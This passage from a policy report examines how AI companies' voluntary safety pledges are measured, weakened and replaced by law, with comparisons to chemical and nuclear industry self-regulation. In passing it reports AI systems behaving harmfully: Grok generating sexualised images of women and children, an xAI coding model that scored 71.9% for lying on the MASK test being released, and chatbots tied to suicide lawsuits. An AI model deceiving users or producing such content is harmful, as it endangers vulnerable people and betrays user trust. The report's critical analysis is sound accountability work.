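| Not disclosed, and outsiders can't test it | Screen training data for CSAM; stress-test models for child safety; train crisis reviewers; warn other companies about election fakes | 4 |

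Four assessors could agree on all of this and still publish different scores.

| Treatment of the four undisclosed promises | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not kept | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Give each half a point | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Count them as kept | 8 of 10 | 80% |

The first and last rows are the lower and upper bounds. If *k* promises passed, *f* failed and *u* are undisclosed, the true rate lies between *k*/(*k* + *f* + *u*) and (*k* + *u*)/(*k* + *f* + *u*). The gap between the bounds is the undisclosed share, here 40 percentage points, and only more evidence can narrow it.

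The scores in between depend on guesses about the undisclosed promises. Giving half a point for each assumes that the company keeps half of them. Leaving them out assumes that it keeps them as often as the others, and also rewards secrecy. If the company had said nothing about the two promises it failed to keep, and nobody had tested them, it would have scored 100%. Counting undisclosed promises as failures is harsher, but it rewards companies for documenting promises even when they don't keep them. An assessor who read only the documents would credit all six disclosed promises, including the two that failed, and would also reach 60%.

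It's better to publish both bounds and the number of undisclosed items. In its annual report, Thorn found no gap in 11 cases where a principle applied and at least one gap in 16, but it published no comparison for another 65 pairs of company and principle. If the principle applied in all 65, signatories fully carried it out in 12% to 83% of cases. The 41% in the table covers only companies that agreed to a gap analysis, and even the 12% relies on those companies' own accounts.

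When a company doesn't report on a commitment, an assessor should also record whether it was never asked, didn't reply, skipped the item or gave a reason for declining. The Brennan Center reports that 65.5% of its "not met" ratings went to companies that filed no report on that occasion, and 34.5% to companies that filed one but skipped the commitment. A skipped item is more informative than a missing report because the company had read the question, as when Anthropic answered Senator Warner on seven commitments but not on public education. Some silence is legitimate, as Wang and colleagues accept, because details about how a company protects its models could help someone steal them.

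### Who gets assessed, and who answers

Assessors tend to pick famous companies, which usually raises the rate for documented measures. In Wang and colleagues' scores, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies with good news are also more likely to answer questions about their progress. Wang and colleagues note that in 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven White House signatories how they were doing. Six replied, and the seventh, Inflection, later received the lowest score of the seven. The six that replied averaged 74%, compared with 53% for all 16 companies, so a reader who heard only from those six would have had much too favorable a view of the whole group. Inflection was a small company, though, and may have lacked the staff to reply.

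Product testers have the opposite bias, because they choose products that have already drawn complaints from parents, critical reporting or lawsuits, as with ChatGPT and self-harm. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it probably makes the failure rate they find higher than it would be for a random sample of products.

Pledges that are easy to keep also raise the rate. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives, and all 16 had joined a forum for sharing information. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats. A company can improve its record by promising what it already does. Assessors can limit this by marking which measures existed before the pledge and reporting a separate rate for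 the rest.

### The AI Safety Index

A rate is also meaningful only if the promise stays the same, and some of the best-known AI safety promises have changed. The main evidence comes from the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, press reports, test results and a company survey, and organized it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The table gives the overall results and those for the two domains that matter most here.

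| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | C− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. A C+ is worth 2.3 on its scale, and the institute seems to round scores down, so the C is probably right.

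For these grades, the experts judged the quality of each company's practices, so a C doesn't mean that a company kept some fixed share of its promises. Several indicators under "voluntary cooperation" record whether a company signed something.

The finding about weakened promises concerns catastrophic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had said they would pause if their models came near certain danger thresholds, and the institute found that all four have since "weakened or voided" those pledges. Reviewers wrote that Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework also lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had backslid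 too.

None of this shows that the four companies weakened their promises on child abuse material, elections or self-harm. The institute covers present harms in a separate domain, where it assesses outcomes "rather than commitments or processes". Four of the domain's nine indicators are sets of safety tests for models. Others cover watermarks, privacy and military use, and none is specifically about elections. The institute admits that this domain probably understates real harm.

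Child safety and self-harm appear mainly in the record of incidents. Reviewers criticised xAI for the sexualised images Grok made, Meta for its record on children's safety, and OpenAI and Google over lawsuits about suicides. The Raine family alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI removed longstanding safeguards in the months before their son's death. This is the closest thing to a weakened self-harm promise, but it is the family's allegation and not a finding by the institute.

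Some companies dispute parts of this record. Google says Character.AI, the subject of several of the suits, is a separate company that designed and managed its own models. Meta's spokesman accused New Mexico's attorney general of "cherrypicking" documents about Meta's chatbots, although a jury later found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety.

### Objections to the institute

The institute isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Its views also affect the indicators. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a company could keep every promise and still look worse for disagreeing. Another gives credit for answering the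 institute's survey. All five companies that answered rank above the four that didn't, perhaps because they had more to report, but also because their answers gave the reviewers more to credit.

Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, since one indicator favours companies that keep their best models' weights private. But Z.ai, which also releases the weights of its best model, ranked four places higher. Mistral also scored lowest of the eight companies tested on HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford.

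The institute's stance matters much less for the finding on pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. It still takes judgement to decide whether a change is a retreat or a sensible correction. Axios published no reply from the four companies on this point.

### Counting pledges that change

A company can raise the share of its pledges that it keeps by dropping the ones it isn't keeping. Under the EU's disinformation code, eleven services cut the measures they accepted from 845 to 581. If they had been carrying out 500 all along, their rate would have risen from 59% to 86% without any change in what they did.

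To prevent this, an assessor should keep every pledge on the original list in the denominator and add a column showing whether each is still in force, reworded, withdrawn or expired. The Munich election accord would be marked "expired", and Google's 2018 promise not to pursue AI for weapons would be marked "withdrawn". Google deleted that section of its AI principles in February 2025, and the Future of Life Institute had to cite an archived copy to show the original wording.

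Catching such changes takes a routine more than any special skill.

1. On the day of the pledge, save the page as a file and submit its address to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. An outside copy is harder to dispute than a screenshot.
2. Save the related documents too, such as usage policies, help pages and model reports. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the banned uses in its usage policy but kept a ban on weapons in another document. Someone who followed only one of the two would have misjudged the change.
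3. Check again on fixed dates and after each major model release, and use software that highlights differences between two texts. Look for "will" becoming "may", new conditions such as "where appropriate", and numbers or dates that have gone.
4. Record when the change could have happened. If the archive has the old wording on 3 March and the new wording on 20 May, the company changed it somewhere in between.
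5. Ask the company why it made the change, and publish the answer or the lack of one.

Archives often miss apps and pages behind a login, where many self-harm safeguards are. A page can also stay unchanged after the feature it describes is gone, as with Google's "Double check" button, so comparing texts can't replace testing the product.

Assessments need dated copies as well. Wang and colleagues report an average company score of 53% in the full paper and 52% in the abstract on the publisher's site. The company scores in the paper average 52.5%, so the difference may be only rounding, but anyone quoting the figure should say which version it came from.

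### Trackers for the three harms

Most trackers of AI companies' promises deal with catastrophic risk or general transparency. The Future of Life Institute lists several, including SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks and two sites by Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims. It says both of Stein-Perlman's sites were last updated in September 2025. No public tracker seems to compare the old and new wording of pledges across child safety, elections and self-harm, so an assessor has to compile that history.

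For child safety, the closest substitutes for a count of kept pledges are Thorn's reports and Australia's six-monthly notices. The notices are better for spotting measures a company has dropped, but they track companies' conduct rather than the wording of their pledges.

For elections, the AI Elections Accord page is a useful baseline for 2024, and Bernard's comparison shows what some companies had dropped by June 2026. In the Verified Voting letter, civil society groups asked companies to publish periodic transparency reports, which would make such comparisons much easier.

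Of the three topics, self-harm has the least research, with only one comparison of company policies, by Saltz and Leibowicz. Someone could repeat that comparison every six months with little more than a spreadsheet and archived pages.

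## What makes companies keep or drop a pledge

Eight explanations come up repeatedly for why companies keep some pledges and drop others: precise wording, low cost, visibility to outsiders, membership of an industry body, competition, political pressure, lawsuits and the law. Nobody has tested any of them with an experiment on AI companies. The evidence comes mostly from comparing companies and looking at the order of events, and it usually fits more than one explanation. Researchers have better data on older voluntary programmes in the chemical and nuclear industries, where they could measure pollution and breakdowns.

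### Precise wording

A company has less room to dispute whether it kept a pledge to release a feature by 30 September than whether it kept a pledge to "support" child safety. OpenAI met both of its firm deadlines for self-harm features, but it released its trusted contact feature, which had no deadline, 254 days after first raising the idea. However, companies tend to announce a date once the work is nearly finished, so the deadlines may have reflected progress rather than caused it.

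Precise wording did not go with higher scores in the assessment by Wang and colleagues. The White House commitment on protecting model weights is fairly specific, for instance in limiting access to staff whose jobs require it, yet companies averaged only about 20% on it. They averaged 55% on the commitment on societal risks, which includes the vague promise to protect children. Vague commitments can be easier to satisfy because almost any relevant activity may count.

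A precise pledge makes a breach easier to see. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule xAI published in August 2025 against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

In February 2026, critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had more room to dispute the claim, and called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Two outside analysts disagreed, but no independent body could settle the matter. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but anyone can check the xAI example against the published number. Precise wording helps outsiders prove that a company broke a promise, but this matters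 only if they can act on the proof.

### Low cost

In the White House scores, companies did far better on describing what their models can do than on guarding against insider threats. Describing a model also advertises it, while guarding against insiders costs money and attracts no customers. This fits the idea that companies keep promises that cost them little, though if they were already doing these things, the pledge didn't change their behavior.

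Cost can't explain every gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company which copied the best practice of each of its competitors would score 54%, three times the current median. At least one company could already afford each of those practices, although none has paid for all of them together. Outsiders can't properly test whether cost explains the gaps because companies don't publish what their safeguards cost. For self-harm, it would help to know how much companies spend on human review for each parental alert.

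### Visibility to outsiders

Companies have fixed several faults soon after outsiders found them. Meta removed rules allowing romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about them, and OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handle voter guides after the Washington Post contacted them. These cases are better evidence than a comparison of scores that outside scrutiny can prompt changes, because each change followed a question about that exact fault. They don't show that the companies fixed similar faults nobody had asked about.

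Companies also seem quieter about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks for catastrophic risks. Of the commitments that changed, 75% became weaker or disappeared. In their own accounts of the changes, the companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

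The gaps may be innocent, because the people who write a change log might record only the edits they know about. But there is no obvious reason why they would then miss edits that weaken a pledge more often than other edits.

The 75% figure may be somewhat too high. When a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. One of Anthropic's Claude models also did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently.

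A company may drop a pledge even when the public can see the change. Anthropic publishes copies of its safety policy with every edit marked, but in February 2026 it still dropped its promise to pause development.

### Membership of an industry body

In Wang and colleagues' scores, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked highest. Grouping the scores by type of company shows that company size doesn't explain this, even though Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have large policy and security teams.

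| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members, start-ups | Anthropic, OpenAI | 82% |
| Forum members, large technology companies | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 71% |
| Non-members listed on the stock market | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce | 42% |
| Non-members, start-ups | Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI, Stability AI | 39% |

Start-ups in the forum scored higher than its large companies, while start-ups and listed companies outside it scored almost the same. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, scored lowest, though it was also the last to sign. Nvidia had signed over 15 months before the cut-off and scored 50%.

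Signing early doesn't explain much either. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, but six of the seven early signatories are the forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. That is only one company, but its score gives no sign that signing early helped companies outside the forum.

Forum membership itself also raises members' scores slightly, because the researchers awarded one of the 30 indicators largely for belonging to the forum. Without that indicator, members' lead over non-members falls from 34 percentage points to 32.

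A better explanation is that the promises suited these companies. The White House wrote them for developers of the most powerful models, and all six members build such models. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the promises more closely matched the early signatories' business practices. The forum may have helped too, since it publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. But Amazon and Meta joined it only in May 2024, ten months after they signed, so membership can't explain everything they did.

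### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers have studied a much older industry pledge in more depth. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The American chemical industry's reputation suffered, and in 1989 its trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. Every member had to adopt it.

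The programme had the same weaknesses as many AI pledges. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. Companies assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data from the official US register of toxic emissions for 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of alcohol. They then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

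Members were dirtier than average for their line of business when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The annual rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about two among members. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders couldn't tell a polluter that joined from a clean company. Campaigners may then have put more pressure on companies that hadn't joined.

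When the study compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement down.

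Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised this analysis because companies choose whether to join, so members might have done worse even without the programme. The comparison over time also relied on the few companies that joined or left, and on production figures that plants often reported incorrectly. For example, a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

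They dealt with the first problem by looking at a company's other plants. Local pressure on Dow Chemical in New Jersey, for example, would give it more reason to join Responsible Care but shouldn't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. This separates the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. An early draft found no reduction in pollution on average. The final analysis, of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The estimate clearly depends on the method, but neither version found that the pledge reduced pollution.

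The industry replied that the programme had changed. It had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required all members to get outside certification.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) tested that change using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic also found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

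These results suggest that audits alone may not make AI companies keep their pledges. An auditor can certify that a company has a procedure for reducing pollution without requiring it to pollute less. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a company has a crisis protocol without checking how many teenagers in danger the protocol misses.

Research on another pollution scheme shows that a voluntary programme can easily be credited with improvements that are part of a wider trend. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut certain toxic releases by a third and then by half. According to Innes and Sam (2008), one study found that the programme led to significant reductions, but a later one argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time. Because chatbots are improving generally, the same problem arises when a company credits a pledge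 for safer replies.

### Where self-regulation worked

The American nuclear industry is the usual example of success. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to help them run reactors more safely. According to a presentation hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a typical plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the 1980s and none three decades later. INPO itself, in a report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, says that radiation doses and staff accidents fell to a seventh of their 1980s levels.

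Both accounts favour INPO, but neither separates the effect of its work from that of better equipment or government rules. Plants also have a financial incentive to shut down less often. Still, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a book-length study of the industry, Rees also judged its self-regulation a surprising success.

INPO had no legal authority over the power companies, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), but it had other ways to influence them. Its ratings affected their insurance premiums. The full GAO report explains that the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also inspect plants and fine their owners. King and Lenox write that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

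AI developers resemble nuclear companies in that there are few of them and a scandal at one damages the rest. But regulation protected nuclear companies from much of the competition AI developers face. US developers also have no regulator that can shut down an unsafe chatbot as quickly as the NRC could shut down a reactor. According to Claims Journal, the nuclear industry's approach was discussed in 2010 as a model for offshore drilling, to be added to strong federal regulation.

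### Competition

A company that spends money or time on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI developer weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its safety policy, said the old version created "enormous" pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise would have meant slowing down. He didn't believe this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both men were explaining their own company's retreat, and competition is a more flattering reason than a loss of interest in the promise. But their explanation is more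 believable because two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Competition probably matters less for the promises on child safety, elections and self-harm, because a helpline banner doesn't delay a model by six months, as a pause might. Age limits put a company at more of a disadvantage, because a teenager whom its chatbot turns away can open another. TikTok explicitly tied its remaining fact-checking commitments under the EU's disinformation code to what similar services did.

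Companies may also copy one another's safeguards, as Meta may have done with OpenAI's parental alert. The two companies may have been competing for parents' trust, but both were also facing lawsuits and questions from regulators.

### Political pressure

Officials can embarrass a company into signing a pledge, but they often lose interest before the company has to keep it. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories it names. Some of the eight may have lacked the staff, or seen little reason to write a policy for models less powerful than those of the leading companies.

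Officials in other countries have made the threat behind a voluntary scheme clearer. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) point out that agencies in Japan and Europe can use the prospect of stricter rules to get companies to join.

The change of US president in January 2025 should offer a good test of whether companies kept the voluntary commitments of 2023 because of political pressure. The new administration revoked federal AI safety requirements but did not cancel the commitments. If political pressure was the reason, companies' scores should have fallen afterwards. Wang and colleagues collected evidence up to 31 December 2024, so their scores are an almost perfect baseline, but nobody seems to have scored the same 30 indicators again.

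Several companies did weaken promises around that time. Large platforms cut their commitments under the EU code in January 2025, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons the next month. But competition between AI developers was also intensifying, and the EU was preparing to make the code part of its audits, so the change of president is only one possible cause.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can make going without a safeguard cost a company more than having one. It can also force the company to hand over documents and explain its decisions under oath. The table lists the main legal events for OpenAI alongside its new safeguards.

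| Date | Legal event | OpenAI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raine family sues over their son's suicide | Says parental controls will come "soon" |
| 2 September 2025 | | Promises controls and alerts within a month |
| 29 September 2025 | | Releases both |
| 20 January 2026 | | Begins releasing age prediction |
| 7 May 2026 | | Releases trusted contact |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues | |
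| 18 August 2026 | | Releases ChatGPT for Teens |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue | |

The eight states sued after OpenAI had released all of these features, so the suits didn't cause the releases. But OpenAI may have expected to be sued. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general had begun investigating the company before he went to court. The pressure therefore began before the complaint.

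The timing of the Raine case best fits the idea that a lawsuit can make a company act. Within a week of the suit, OpenAI went from promising parental controls "soon" to setting a firm deadline, and it released them 34 days after the suit. That is very little time to build and test such a system from nothing, so OpenAI had probably already started. The suit could have made it finish sooner or publicize the work more, but the boy's death and the news coverage of it could have had the same effect without a lawsuit.

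Florida sued 78 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, but OpenAI had promised a version that would apply automatically to under-18s nine months before the suit. Dated internal plans would show whether the suit changed the schedule, and the courts may eventually make some of them public.

States tend to sue the market leader, which also makes it hard to tell whether lawsuits cause companies to add safeguards. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the complaints described in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A company that size has more money for safeguards and more users who might come to harm, so it would probably add more safety features than a small competitor even if nobody sued. OpenAI replied to the suits that it had already built protections for children and would continue to improve them.

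AI companies have moved somewhat faster than social media companies did. According to an Associated Press comparison in ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026), OpenAI introduced teen accounts about four years after it launched ChatGPT, while Meta, which bought Instagram in 2012, didn't introduce them there until 2024. The article says scrutiny of social media "perhaps" motivated AI companies, and the dates alone don't support a stronger conclusion.

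A settlement is much clearer evidence, because the company agrees in writing to make changes. In August 2026 Meta settled claims from nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has to pay for a safeguard has a reason to want its competitors to pay for it too. In October OpenAI's spokesman similarly called for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

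Eight states are suing OpenAI, which they accuse of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They are suing under consumer protection laws, under which a company's voluntary promise can become evidence against it. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones.

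### Laws that took over from pledges

Three laws now require some of what companies had promised voluntarily.

| Law | In force | What companies must now do | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion-chatbot act (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a crisis referral; remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours | Parental alerts and trusted contacts |
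| US Take It Down Act | Criminal ban from 19 May 2025; platform duty from 19 May 2026 | Remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request | Cleaning training data and stress-testing models |
| EU AI Act, labelling duty | 2 August 2026 | Mark AI-made output so that software can recognise it; disclose deepfakes | Platforms' promises to find and label what users post |

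The California act lets people sue if a violation injures them. From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That figure, like OpenAI's own counts, won't show how many people needed a referral and didn't get one.

Break reminders could be the first real test of the act. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT in California in 2026, it saw no reminders in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. That would have been at most a broken promise before the act, but it might now be a violation if a court decides that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot and that several chats count as one continuing conversation.

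The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule came too late for the images Grok made of women and children around New Year 2026, because platforms had until that May to set up a removal process. The rule also applies only after someone asks for an image to be removed. It doesn't require developers to stop their models from making the images, which is what the Safety by Design signatories had promised to work on.

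The EU's AI Act turns the weakest part of two pledges, marking AI-generated content, into a legal duty. Like Safety by Design, though, it requires marking only as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission also proposed in late 2025 to give existing image and video generators more time to comply, so a missing watermark in autumn 2026 wasn't automatically a breach.

These laws are recent, and no published test seems to compare the same products before and after any of them. The restrictions that Chai and Chub AI introduced in Australia are some early evidence that binding rules change behaviour. Competition and bad publicity can affect a company in several countries at once, so a change made in only one country is more likely to be a response to that country's regulator.

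Companies sometimes respond to a coming law by promising less, as the platforms did under the EU disinformation code. According to Gallagher, Anthropic did something similar just before SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect. It published a separate document to comply with the law and kept its more detailed safety policy voluntary. Companies may break fewer promises once those promises are legally enforceable, partly because they have removed the difficult ones.

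### Do pledges speed up the law or delay it?

Lawmakers can use pledges as models for regulation. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code for general-purpose AI all require companies to write safety frameworks like the ones they had published voluntarily. Gallagher argues that lawmakers had to build on the industry's approach to get anything passed. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks this is an advantage, because the technology changes too quickly for officials to decide on the best standards. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments said they would follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

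But a law based on a pledge can have the same faults. Zhu points out that California requires a company to justify changes to its framework within 30 days but not to list them. SB 53 also lets companies write much of their own standard and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Critics argue that companies make pledges to avoid regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Michael Givel, who used confidential documents from the chemical trade association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to prevent regulation. For AI, the order of events in Washington fits this argument. In March 2026 the White House proposed overriding state AI laws without adding federal requirements for safety frameworks or outside checks. Six months later it announced another set of voluntary promises. That doesn't prove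 the promises delayed a law, because the administration already opposed stricter regulation.

If pledges have delayed legislation on child safety and self-harm, the delay has been fairly short. Congress passed the Take It Down Act about a year after the first companies signed Safety by Design, and California passed its chatbot act within weeks of OpenAI's promises on self-harm. But the Munich accord on elections lapsed without a US federal law to replace it.

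The two arguments are compatible, because a pledge can both influence what a law says and postpone it. A theoretical study by Dawson and Segerson, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe, suggests that the threat of stricter rules can keep a voluntary programme credible. Even when some companies do nothing, enough of the others may cut pollution because they would lose more under those rules. If the programme convinces lawmakers to drop the threat, the companies lose their main reason to keep it going.
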